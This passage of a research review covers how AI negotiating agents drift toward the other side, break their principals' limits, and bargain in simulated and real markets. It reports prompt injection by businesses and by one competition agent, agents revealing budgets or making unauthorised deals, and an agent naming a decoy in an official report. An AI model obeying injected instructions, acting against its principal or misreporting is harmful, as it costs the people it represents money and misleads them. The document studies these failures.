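GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of a sample in which it had flagged about half of the conversations for echoing. (The stated sample was 150 conversations, but the percentages for each kind of purchase are consistent with 30 conversations per kind, or 90 in total.) The reviewers found no echoing in about 13% of the flagged conversations, and found it in about 4% of the unflagged ones.

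These error rates make it possible to correct the counts roughly. In a comparison of judges, GPT-4o flagged 28% of conversations, and the corrected figure is

0.28 × 0.87 + 0.72 × 0.04 ≈ 0.27

so the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have undercounted because three other judge models flagged more, but the human verdicts don't support this. At the extremes, a reported 70% becomes about 62%, and a reported 5% becomes about 9%. This assumes that the judge makes the same errors with every model. Even so, the differences between the best and worst models are far too large to be judging errors alone.

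A more basic problem is that the criteria for echoing may also cover a different kind of mistake. The reviewers used the same written criteria as the judge, GPT-4o, so their agreement shows only that they apply the criteria alike, not that the criteria are right. The customer's agent is an assistant and had a tool for saving offers, so "I've saved that offer for you" would be a good message to the traveller. The agent may have mistaken the hotel's agent for its own client instead of taking the hotel's side. That is still a failure, but it could need a different remedy. Welcoming Mr. Smith to the hotel is harder to explain this way.

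### Three ways of assigning the role

Shekkizhar and colleagues also tested three prompts to see whether clearer instructions would prevent echoing. The minimal prompt only told the agent that it represented a customer. The second told it to act as someone who needed a room and wanted good value. The third added that it represented only the customer's interests and wasn't responsible for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64–73% of conversations whichever prompt it received, and OpenAI's models gave mixed results. The researchers conclude that echoing is not just a result of poor prompting.

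However, the rest of the instructions stayed the same, and parts of them could confuse a person. They described the customer's agent as having "flexibility in pricing and room assignments", which the hotel controls. The third prompt had the agent book a room "for yourself", but according to the instructions below it, the room was for a human. The term "customer agent" also sounds like "customer service agent". GPT-5 rarely echoed with the same instructions, so these faults can't be the whole cause, but fixing them might have lowered the echoing rates of weaker models.

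### Fading attention to the instructions

One possible cause is that an agent's instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. According to Ko and Geiping, Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself. Leins, Haase and colleagues explain in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) that Li's team suspected attention decay.

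Attention sets how much weight a model gives each earlier piece of text, and the weights always add up to 1. If a model weighted every word equally, a 500-word system prompt would receive half of the attention in a 1,000-word transcript and a tenth in a 5,000-word one. Real attention is far from equal, but the prompt still shares a fixed total with a growing amount of other text.

This fits the late start of most echoing. It doesn't explain why models in conversations of similar length differed so much, or why GPT-5's rare cases came early. It also doesn't explain why the agents shifted toward the other side. An agent that had merely lost track of its instructions could become vague or change the subject, and it would have no particular reason to start working for the hotel.

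### The Assistant Axis

A second line of research examines activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used activations to study persona drift, in which a model gradually moves away from its usual or assigned character. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public.

They asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in every role. They then averaged the activations for each role and calculated

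*v* = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average across the roles)

The direction *v* is the Assistant Axis. A reply far along it comes from a model acting as its usual helpful assistant. Pushing activations in the opposite direction made the models more likely to claim a human name and history, and pushing further often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

The researchers then followed conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, and moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI's own nature. The latest user message predicted the next reply's position fairly well, accounting for 53–77% of the variation, but it accounted for only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So a model's position seems to depend more on the latest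 message than on steady drift.

Lu and colleagues also found a way to limit this drift, called activation capping. If *h* is the current activation, *v* has length 1, and τ is the lowest allowed position on the axis, the program replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

If τ is 3, a reply at position 5 doesn't move, because the minimum is 0. For a reply at position 1, the minimum is −2, so the program adds 2*v*, which moves the reply to 3. With the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers to manipulative role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the model's scores on the researchers' ability tests.

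Capping might encourage echoing, because a customer's agent that offers further assistance seems to be moving toward the assistant end, and capping only stops movement away from it. An upper limit might work better for a customer's agent, and replacing min with max in the formula would set one. This is a guess, since Lu and colleagues studied models talking to simulated users, not pairs of agents with opposed roles. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) also reports that limits set using English text did not carry over to other languages.

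### Training as a helpful assistant

The third explanation is that companies mostly train chat models to be assistants. The models get far more training in offering help than in being a customer, so a model playing a customer may revert to offering help. This would explain why customers' agents echo more often than sellers' agents.

The closest evidence comes from *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that play human users in chatbot tests. The researchers showed Qwen 3.5 9B 720 real conversations and had it reflect on each one twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. The average difference in activations between the two roles gave them a "user" direction. This direction was modestly opposed to most of the 20 assistant-like traits they checked, and most opposed to being accommodating, rational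 and cooperative.

The researchers could also use this direction to change the model's behaviour. Pushing activations toward the user end at one layer made requests sound more like a real user's, raising a judge's average rating from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5. Pushing the other way lowered it to 1.05. In 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, the model's activation along the user direction declined over time, whether or not the prompt included a detailed profile of the user. Echoing would require this kind of decline. But most of the evidence comes from one small model, and its partner was an assistant, not a salesperson.

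Shekkizhar and colleagues also found signs of this confusion in the models' written reasoning. After one hotel booking, a customer's agent reasoned that "the user" wouldn't care about its score, although it was talking only to the hotel's agent. The models rarely checked in writing whether a reply suited their role. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and sometimes it seemed to justify a decision the model had already made.

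Assistant training can't be the whole explanation, because every model in the Salesforce study had some of it and a few rarely echoed. The patient role is also about as different from an assistant's as the hotel guest role is, yet most models never echoed in the medical setting. Compared with fading attention, training seems to explain the direction of the change better but its timing less well. The two could work together if an agent falls back on its training as its instructions lose influence.

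### Confusion over who said what

Another, simpler cause may be mislabelled messages. Chat models receive a labelled transcript, usually with "user" for the other party's messages and "assistant" for the model's own. If a program gives two agents the same labelled transcript, one of them receives its own messages under the wrong label.

Luo and Laban (2026) tested this in *SPASM* with conversations between a client who had an everyday problem and a second agent. They paired GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in all nine combinations. With an ordinary shared history, human reviewers found echoing in 9–82% of conversations, depending on the pair. Rates were highest, at 57–82%, when GPT-4o-mini played the client. In one conversation, the client had started giving advice by turn 3, asking whether the other agent had thought about creating a budget.

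The researchers then relabelled the history separately for each agent, without changing the wording, so that its own messages appeared as "self" and the other agent's as "partner". Human reviewers found no echoing in the relabelled conversations, but the judge model still flagged 3–24% of them. Low echoing rates measured by a judge model alone may therefore reflect false positives.

Wrong labels can cause a great deal of echoing, but correcting them probably wouldn't have fixed the Salesforce agents. The code that Shekkizhar and colleagues published for one of their remedies identifies an agent's own messages by the label "assistant", so the agents apparently echoed even with the right labels. Their partner's messages would still have arrived in the place normally used for a person asking for help.

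### Reminders and structured replies

The most successful remedy in the Salesforce study was to make each agent state its role in every reply. The agent filled in two fields, first a short description of its role and then its message, and the program sent only the message to the other side. This probably helps because when the model starts the message, it has just written, for example, that it represents the customer.

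Structured replies reduced echoing to 9% for the GPT and Claude Sonnet models. Shekkizhar and colleagues did not test them on Gemini 2.5, which had trouble combining tools with structured output. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate without structured replies, 70%, so it would be misleading to say that they reduced echoing from 70% to 9%.

An earlier attempt failed because the agents copied their role reminders into their replies. Every few turns, the program had added a reminder of the agent's role to the end of one of the agent's own past messages. One customer's agent told the hotel "You're all set" for the stay, then printed a heading about reasserting its identity, followed by "You are a customer agent."

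Leins and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting a temporary reminder just before a reply and deleting it afterwards, so the other agent never saw it. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller open models. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. A panel of the same four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

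| Reminder | Rating at the start | At the end | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full role description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Instructions written for the latest drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every kind of reminder slowed the drift, but none stopped it, and the effect wore off quickly. When reminders repeated the full description on a fixed schedule, the rating rose by 0.8 points on average over the stretches that followed a reminder and fell by 5.2 points over the others. Reminding the model only after it had drifted worked no better overall than a fixed schedule.

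The 87% figure probably overstates how well the last method works, because a separate model wrote those instructions after seeing which symptom scores had fallen on the same 18-item scale that the researchers used to measure the result. Some of the decline may also be natural, since a student who has already described a distracting lesson might move on. Still, a specific correction such as "you are the guest, and your limit is $150" seems more promising than telling an agent to remember its role.

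Changing a model's activations is less dependable. When Jeong and colleagues pushed a simulated student strongly toward the user end, it expressed doubt in 57% of its messages, against 34% for real students, and followed its individual profile less closely. A traveller's agent might likewise sound more like a guest but lose track of what its own traveller wants. In long coding sessions, *ContextEcho* (2026) found that steering along one tested axis did not restore a model's usual manner. Adding a single exchange did, but it appeared to make models more compliant in general rather than correct the drift.

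### Evidence from newer models

Most of the models in the Salesforce study are now old, and there is little direct evidence about echoing in their successors. The 2026 study with the $24,000 settlement covered more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent again had its own principal. The study's list of 20 kinds of failure does not include echoing, which is mildly encouraging, especially since the two studies share a lead author. But the researchers say the list isn't exhaustive and their automatic tagging may have missed failures, and they don't estimate how often each kind occurs.

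The two studies also delivered messages differently. In the 2025 study, the other agent's words arrived as an ordinary chat message. In the 2026 study, each agent worked inside a program such as Claude Code and used separate tools to send and receive messages. An agent may be less likely to mistake its partner for its own client when the partner's words arrive as a tool result. Neither study tested this, but running the same booking both ways would be an easy check.

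The newer agents still sometimes favoured the other side without speaking as if they belonged to it. One shopper's agent noticed that a merchant claimed to be out of stock while a warehouse record showed units available, but it gave up on the purchase anyway. Others followed their own side's instructions too faithfully. One agent had a private memo with instructions to hide which computer had carried out an attack, and it named a decoy in its official report even after another agent had sent proof of the real one.

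## Negotiation experiments: the prices and terms agents agree to

An agent can stay in role throughout a conversation and still get its principal a poor price. To measure this, researchers give each side a private limit, let the agents haggle, and record the final price.

### One sale and three ways it can go wrong

Suppose a buyer will pay at most $100 for a used bicycle and the seller will take no less than $70. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices they would accept. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off than no sale, so the bargaining range runs from $70 to $100. The surplus is the total gain from trading, here $30, and the price determines how the two sides split it. At $85 each side gains $15, while at $96 the buyer gains $4 and the seller gains $26.

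If the buyer's agent pays $96, it stays within her limit but makes a bad deal, because she gets little of the surplus. If it pays $105, it has made an unauthorised deal, as has a seller's agent that accepts $65. If the agents give up without agreeing, they have missed a deal, and the $30 is lost. But if the buyer's limit were $60, no price would suit both sides, and the agents should walk away. Software that compares the price with her limit can block the $105 purchase but not the $96 one.

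An agent drifts when the limits or goals it follows change during a conversation, and none of these results proves that this happened. An agent that would have taken $96 in its first reply is a weak bargainer, and it will do as badly in a short conversation as in a long one. Concessions within the agent's limit aren't drift either. One could test for drift by offering the bicycle at $105 early in one conversation and late in another. If the agent refused early and accepted late, its limit would have drifted. Most bargaining studies report final terms and don't make this comparison, so their evidence about drift is indirect.

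### Strong bargainers against weak ones

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate the prices of real electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer knew its budget. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, for each of 50 products at five budget levels, a full schedule of 20,250 negotiations. The buyer always made the first offer, and each negotiation was limited to 30 rounds. After each round, GPT-4o recorded the latest price and judged whether the buyer had accepted, rejected or kept bargaining.

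The researchers then compared 39 sales that a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, and three weaker ones had all completed:

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 14B | 11.3% |

Weak buyers paid 1–2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did, and weak sellers received 7–14% less. The sellers' profits must have fallen by a larger percentage, because their costs don't fall with the sale price. In the bicycle sale, the seller makes a profit of $15 at a price of $85, but only $6.50 at a price 10% lower. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so houses dominate these figures, which may not hold for cheaper goods such as headphones.

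This looks like weak bargaining rather than drift. Among six sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, larger ones got better prices in both roles, and nothing in the results suggests that the smaller ones started well and then got worse.

A stronger model doesn't always get the better terms, however. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A shop orders *q* units from a manufacturer for a total payment *T*. Each unit costs $30 to make and sells in the shop for $60. Only the shop knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two profits are

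shop = 60 · E[min(*D*, *q*)] − *T*

manufacturer = *T* − 30*q*

where *D* is the uncertain demand, E is again the average, and "min" is there because the shop can't sell more than it ordered or more than customers want. If average demand is 80 and the shop orders 80 units, it will sell about 76 on average and take in about $4,560. The units cost $2,400 to make. The bargaining range for *T* is therefore $2,400 to $4,560, and the surplus is about $2,160.

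When models played against copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. The largest Qwen model, Qwen3-Max, gave up 91% of the surplus when it sold to its own copy. It was also the weakest seller against the other companies' best models, keeping 27%. Gemini 3 Pro split the surplus almost evenly with its copy but took 67% when it bought from the other companies' models. Testing an agent only against its own copy is therefore a poor guide to how it bargains with other models, just as it is a poor guide to its style.

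Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one got better terms. Anthropic's Project Deal, a trial with real goods, had the same result, but Liang and Xu's results show that the advantage may not hold when the models come from different companies.

The patience set in each agent's prompt also had a large effect on the split. The prompt stated what fraction of a profit's value would remain after each extra round, with 0.9 for a patient agent and 0.4 for an impatient one. Buyers got 71% of the surplus when only they were patient and 40% when only the seller was. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the split to patience. But the four conditions in that calculation, which didn't include the company behind the model, explained only 15% of all the variation.

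### Deals outside the limit

Zhu and colleagues told buyers to reject any price above their budget and sellers to reject any price below wholesale cost. Qwen2.5 7B broke its limit in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and 7.9% as a seller. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 6.3% and 5.8%. The DeepSeek models and the newer GPT models mostly kept to their limits, breaking them in 0.4–3.0% of cases as buyers and 0.3–1.8% as sellers. Bargaining skill did not guarantee compliance, since the best bargainer, o3, broke its budget in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini.

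Violations were concentrated among buyers with small budgets. No agent overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price. The two smallest budgets were the wholesale cost, which leaves only one price that suits both sides, and 80% of that cost, which leaves none. In the bicycle sale, the smallest budget would give the buyer $56 when the seller needs $70. Any deal there is unauthorised for at least one side, so the only correct result is no deal. Qwen2.5 7B agreed to sell below cost in almost 18.5% of such cases. This harsh test raises the overall violation rates, but people do sometimes set limits too low for what they want.

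Liang and Xu looked for deals in which one side could expect to lose money, even though both agents had instructions to refuse them. The three weakest models made such deals in 19.2% of negotiations and the middle group in 0.6%, while the three strongest never made one when negotiating against copies of themselves. In 1,440 negotiations between different companies' best models, there were three such deals, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

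Most of these mistakes look like bad arithmetic. In 109 of 138 cases, the shop's agent agreed to pay more than it could expect to take in. It had to estimate average sales under uncertain demand, whereas the manufacturer's agent only had to multiply the order by $30. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 14B, the only two models that didn't reason before answering, made losing deals in 36% and 20% of negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was in the same weak group but did reason, made them in 2.9%. The two models that didn't reason were also among the oldest, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

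An agent that miscalculates hasn't abandoned its instructions, so these cases are poor evidence of drift. The distinction matters less to the principal because, as Liang and Xu point out, a calculation error, a skipped check and disobedience all produce a contract she told the agent to refuse. A separate program that computes the profit would catch all three.

They conclude that firms should ask whether a deal is "one the principal would have authorized", but their own test flags only deals with an expected loss. An agent that got $1 of the $2,160 surplus would pass. Its principal had technically allowed that deal but would probably have refused it if asked.

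### When the budget becomes the price

Agents can also overpay without exceeding their budget. In Zhu and colleagues' study, some of the older and smaller models paid more than the retail price when given the most generous budget, which was 20% above retail. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget early in the conversation. The buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and the seller raised the price toward that figure.

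As in the relay experiments, a number stays the same but its meaning changes. In these negotiations, the change can happen within the first few messages.

Buyers with more money also bargained less. As budgets grew, agents tended to accept the first price below their limit, and the average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of this gap is probably arithmetic, because a buyer with $85 for a $100 item needs a discount of at least 15% to make an authorised deal. Even so, a principal might do better to give her agent a target price as well as a limit.

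### Warmth, dominance and missed deals

The largest study of how an agent's manner affects its deals is a competition led by MIT. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, had 278 people from more than 40 countries write prompts for negotiating agents, and ran 180,098 negotiations between the agents (182,812 in the version published in 2026). In the final round, every pair of agents negotiated the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract, twice each. In the chair sale, agents divided a fixed surplus. The contracts covered several issues, so agents could also create value by trading concessions across them.

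GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (such as friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (such as firmness and assertiveness). Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals, though they earned fewer points in the contract negotiations that ended in a deal. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal but missed more deals. In the chair sale, they still did better overall when failed negotiations were counted.

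A warm agent can earn more on average than a dominant one, even if it gets worse terms in each deal. In an invented example based on the bicycle sale, the warm agent reaches a deal in 95% of its attempts and gains $13 from each deal, while the dominant agent reaches a deal in 75% and gains $16. The warm agent averages $12.35 per attempt and the dominant agent $12.

The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. The competition's ranking also counted how satisfied the other side was, which gave entrants a reason to write warm prompts. Liang and Xu tested the effect of language more directly by limiting their agents to exchanging numbers. The agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of the possible surplus the agents captured fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. Talking seems to help a little, at least when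 the offers are simple.

Preparation may matter more than tone. The competition's top scorer in the contract settings had a prompt that made it work through its priorities, its walk-away point and the other side's likely needs before negotiating, and keep that analysis private. It did well without exploiting its partners, who rated it the second most satisfying agent to deal with, and it also ranked near the top for joint value. However, this is only one prompt among hundreds.

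### Ten things to bargain over

Real purchases often have more than one term. Suppose a paint colour is worth $400 to a car buyer and costs the dealer $100 to provide. If the dealer supplies it for an extra $250, both sides gain $150. If the dealer gives it away, the buyer gains $400 and the dealer loses $100. If the dealer refuses, both miss a chance to gain.

Venkit and colleagues at Salesforce tested this kind of trading on a car purchase with ten variables, including price, warranty, trade-in and delivery date. Agents given information about the other side's top priorities identified what mattered to it with over 70% accuracy but used the knowledge badly. Sellers conceded the buyer's preferred models, colours and interiors, while final prices moved by less than $1,000. Sellers who knew the buyer's priorities got worse results, and the share of failed deals rose from 13% to 22%.

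The researchers attribute these results to the models' agreeableness. That fits the free upgrades, but agreeable sellers should also close more deals, and these closed fewer. Perhaps some sellers gave things away while others held out on the terms the buyer cared about most. Either way, the agents bargained poorly, because they had useful information from the start and failed to use it to make a trade.

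### The first offer to arrive

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied what happens before any haggling starts, when an agent has to choose a seller. Their simulated market at Microsoft had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, messaged some of them, received proposals and paid for one. The customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music, and a purchase that lacked any of these was worthless. The researchers scored each purchase as

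*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is twice the average price of the items, *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and *P* is the price. For a meal that costs $11 on average, paying $10 at a restaurant with live music scores 22 − 10 = 12. The same meal without the music scores −10.

Most of the agents strongly favoured whichever proposal arrived first. According to Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* summary of the study, GPT-4o and Qwen3 4B chose the first of three proposals every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7% and GPT-OSS 20B 80%. Qwen3 14B chose none of them. The figures are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each may come from only about 15 choices, but the preference is too strong to be chance. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offering something better.

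The agents often paid before the other proposals had come in, so they had nothing to compare. This happens at the start of the process and doesn't get worse with more turns. A marketplace could remove the advantage of arriving first by holding all proposals until a deadline.

An opening offer can also influence the rest of a negotiation with a single seller. Venkit and colleagues report that first offers lock in. In Liang and Xu's study, when the shop made the first offer, its opening quantity had a correlation of 0.91 with the final quantity, and its opening payment a correlation of 0.86 with the final one. (A correlation of 1 would mean that one number predicts the other perfectly.)

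Much of the link between the opening offer and the outcome may come from demand. Shops that expected high demand opened at about 78 units on average, and shops that expected low demand opened at about 42. Final orders would follow the same two levels even if nobody paid attention to the opening. Going first also made almost no difference to the split. Buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did. In Zhu and colleagues' study, buyers always opened, so it can't separate the effect of making the first offer from the effect of being the buyer.

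### Do terms get worse as the turns go by?

In the MIT competition, longer conversations were strongly associated with failure to agree. This could easily be because agents whose positions are far apart talk for longer and are also less likely to settle, rather than because long conversations prevent agreement. The association also covers only whether agents reached a deal, not whether late deals had worse terms.

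Liang and Xu found some evidence against a steady decline. The strongest models negotiated for longer than the weakest (3.25 rounds against 2.75) and captured more of the possible surplus (98.9% against 91.0%). GPT-5.2 held out 0.43 rounds longer when selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini than GPT-5-mini did when selling to GPT-5.2, and made an average profit of $931 against $680. A capable agent can use extra rounds to get better terms. The weakest models did best when they settled quickly, which might mean that their errors build up, or only that their easier negotiations ended sooner.

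Perfectly calculating agents would have settled in 1.25 rounds on average, while the models took 2.98. Under the patience numbers in the prompts, profit loses value with each round of delay. With a patience of 0.9, a profit agreed in round 3 keeps 0.9² = 81% of its value, and with 0.4 it keeps only 16%. After this adjustment, the models captured 66% of the surplus. But a round between two models takes seconds, and the researchers treat the adjustment as a stress test. A real firm would lose that much only if every round meant waiting for something slow, such as a manager's approval.

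The clearest case of a conversation going bad is what Zhu and colleagues call deadlock, when agents reach the 30-round limit without a deal or a rejection. Buyers kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, much as the 2017 negotiation bots repeated their demands. Deadlock was most common among weak buyers with small budgets, especially Qwen2.5 7B. In many of these cases, no price was acceptable to both sides, so the agents hadn't missed a deal. Their mistake was to keep talking, which is drift in quality because the later messages served no purpose.

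Most of these negotiations were short. Liang and Xu's agents typically used three of their ten rounds, so their results provide little evidence of what would happen by round 50. So far, the choice of model, the limits in the prompt and the first proposal to arrive have better-documented effects on the terms than the number of turns does.

### Manipulation by the other side

A single message can do more damage than a long conversation. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, some businesses advertised with fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about food poisoning at competitors. Others used prompt injection, text written to look like an instruction so that the customer's agent would obey it. One such message was an emergency notice with an instruction not to contact other restaurants.

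Microsoft reports that GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 4B sent all their payments to the manipulative business under prompt injection. The fake awards and reviews also increased payments to it from GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 4B. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted everything except the strongest injection, and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack.

Injection also worked in the MIT competition. One of the agents that claimed the most value used it to make its counterparts reveal which offers they might accept. Whenever a counterpart proposed worse terms than those, the agent asked how it was supposed to do that. In the bicycle sale, a buyer who learned that the seller would take $70 could refuse every higher price. The agent's counterparts rated it in the bottom 12% for satisfaction, which hurt its overall ranking. In a one-off sale, though, its principal might not care how satisfied the counterpart was.

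Pictures can change what an agent sets out to buy. In 450 scenarios with six models that could read images, Venkit and colleagues had a seller's agent try to talk a buyer's agent out of its preferred choice, for example from a BMW 3 Series to a Tesla. Product photos or images of community posts made the sales pitches about 17% more effective than text alone. In one example, the buyer's agent kept its original choice after a text pitch but switched as early as the second round when the pitch included an infographic. This is closer to drift than accepting a poor price is, because the agent's goal changed during the conversation. The change isn't always a failure, since the principal may want to hear a good argument for a different car. But if she asked for a BMW, the agent should tell her the argument before buying a Tesla.

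### The case for letting agents bargain

The economic argument for delegation is that buying and selling take time as well as money. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) applies the economist Ronald Coase's idea that transaction costs explain much of how firms and markets are organised. These are the costs of finding prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them. An agent can do much of this work for very little, and it can ask for many quotes at once. It also makes some bargaining worthwhile that nobody would otherwise attempt. According to MIT Sloan (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use agents to handle supplier deals at scale.

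The experiments give this argument some support. Even GPT-3.5, haggling against a much stronger seller, got an average of 3% off the retail price. A buyer who would otherwise have paid full price gains from that, although sellers might raise list prices if every customer sent an agent to haggle. In Liang and Xu's study, the agents nearly always reached a deal and captured most of the available surplus.

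Agents also gather information that a price list leaves out. In the Magentic market, the stronger models asked businesses about extras and did better than a rule of buying the cheapest matching items. When Bansal and colleagues gave the agents the three best matches, the best models came close to the highest possible score.

There was less support for the claim that agents can search almost without limit. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total score fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted far more as the list grew, but its results also got worse. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the extra messages filled the agents' transcripts and made them more likely to receive a poor early proposal, which they would then accept. Newer models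 may handle long lists better, but easy search is only useful if the agent waits and compares proposals.

Whether delegation is worthwhile also depends on the size of the purchase. Suppose a weak agent pays 2% more than its principal would have. That is $1.30 on a $65 hotel room, a small amount to pay to avoid haggling, but $700 on a $35,000 car, and many people would spend an afternoon to save that. Zhu and colleagues got the 2% by comparing weak agents with a strong one, and did not test people against their own agents. If no mandate blocks an unauthorised deal, the principal could lose far more money than the saved time is worth.

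Widespread delegation could offset some of the savings. Shahidi and colleagues note that job applications have become so easy to send that many firms report receiving several times more than before. *Agentic markets* describes a similar risk for products, in which low-quality sellers crowd into a market to sell to agents that choose the first acceptable option. The agents in the Magentic market mostly chose this way, so sellers had more to gain from replying faster than from offering a better meal.

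## Trials and deployments with real people, money and goods

In a few trials since 2025, agents have traded people's actual belongings, run small shops and handled email accounts. These trials are smaller and less controlled than the simulations, but the people represented can say whether they got what they wanted. Nobody could do that in the simulated markets, because the cars and meals the agents bought were not real.

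### Project Deal: four copies of one market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long marketplace held in December 2025 for 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office. Each volunteer first talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic used the answers to write the agent's system prompt. Each agent had $100 to spend, which the volunteer later received as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had bought and sold.

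The agents met in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A program called on them in random order, and each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal in ordinary language. Once trading began, the agents could not consult the people they represented, and nobody had to approve a deal. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should work this way outside an experiment.

Four copies of the market ran at the same time, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Only one of the four markets was real, and it was one of the all-Opus ones. The volunteers learned which it was after completing a survey about all four, then brought in their things and exchanged them.

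In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Of the people surveyed, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

The haggling could be very brief. A volunteer named Rowan had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. In an all-Opus market, the agent said it had up to $100 for a bicycle. Another agent offered a folding bike in need of repair for $75, Rowan's agent countered with $55, and they settled on $65. Revealing a budget had cost some buyers money in Zhu and colleagues' simulations, but here the seller's agent didn't take advantage. An exchange of five or six messages leaves little time for drift, so Project Deal is mainly evidence about how well agents represent people from the start.

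### What the stronger model was worth

The same belongings were for sale in every market, so Anthropic could compare an item's price when different models handled it. In the two mixed markets, 44 items sold once through Opus and once through Haiku, for an average of $3.64 more through Opus. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after several buyers bid up its $60 asking price. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. Rowan's agent bought the folding bike for $38 when a Haiku agent was selling it.

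A larger analysis covered all 782 deals in the four markets:

price = item + market + 2.68 × *S* − 2.45 × *B* + noise

*S* is 1 if the seller's agent ran on Opus and 0 if it ran on Haiku, and *B* is the same for the buyer's agent. The item term allows for the fact that some things are worth more than others, and the market term for general differences between the four markets. For one item in one market, the equation gives these differences:

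| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Price compared with Haiku on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | Haiku | $2.68 higher |
| Opus | Opus | $0.23 higher |
| Haiku | Haiku | – |
| Haiku | Opus | $2.45 lower |

If only one side upgrades, the other loses about $2.50 per deal, roughly an eighth of the average price of $20.05. The price hardly changes if both upgrade.

Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the equation's estimate for changing the buyer's model. The two averages cover different sets of items, so the gap probably exaggerates the effect. The equation could exaggerate it too, as Anthropic acknowledges, because the researchers assigned the models at random but not the deals. If Opus agents were better at spotting good opportunities, some of their advantage would come from that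 and not from haggling.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. This is a large difference, since the real market averaged 5.4 deals per person, counting both purchases and sales. Each item was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell through Opus, but that result was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.057).

### Whether people noticed

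The volunteers rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction was 0.2 points higher with Opus, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

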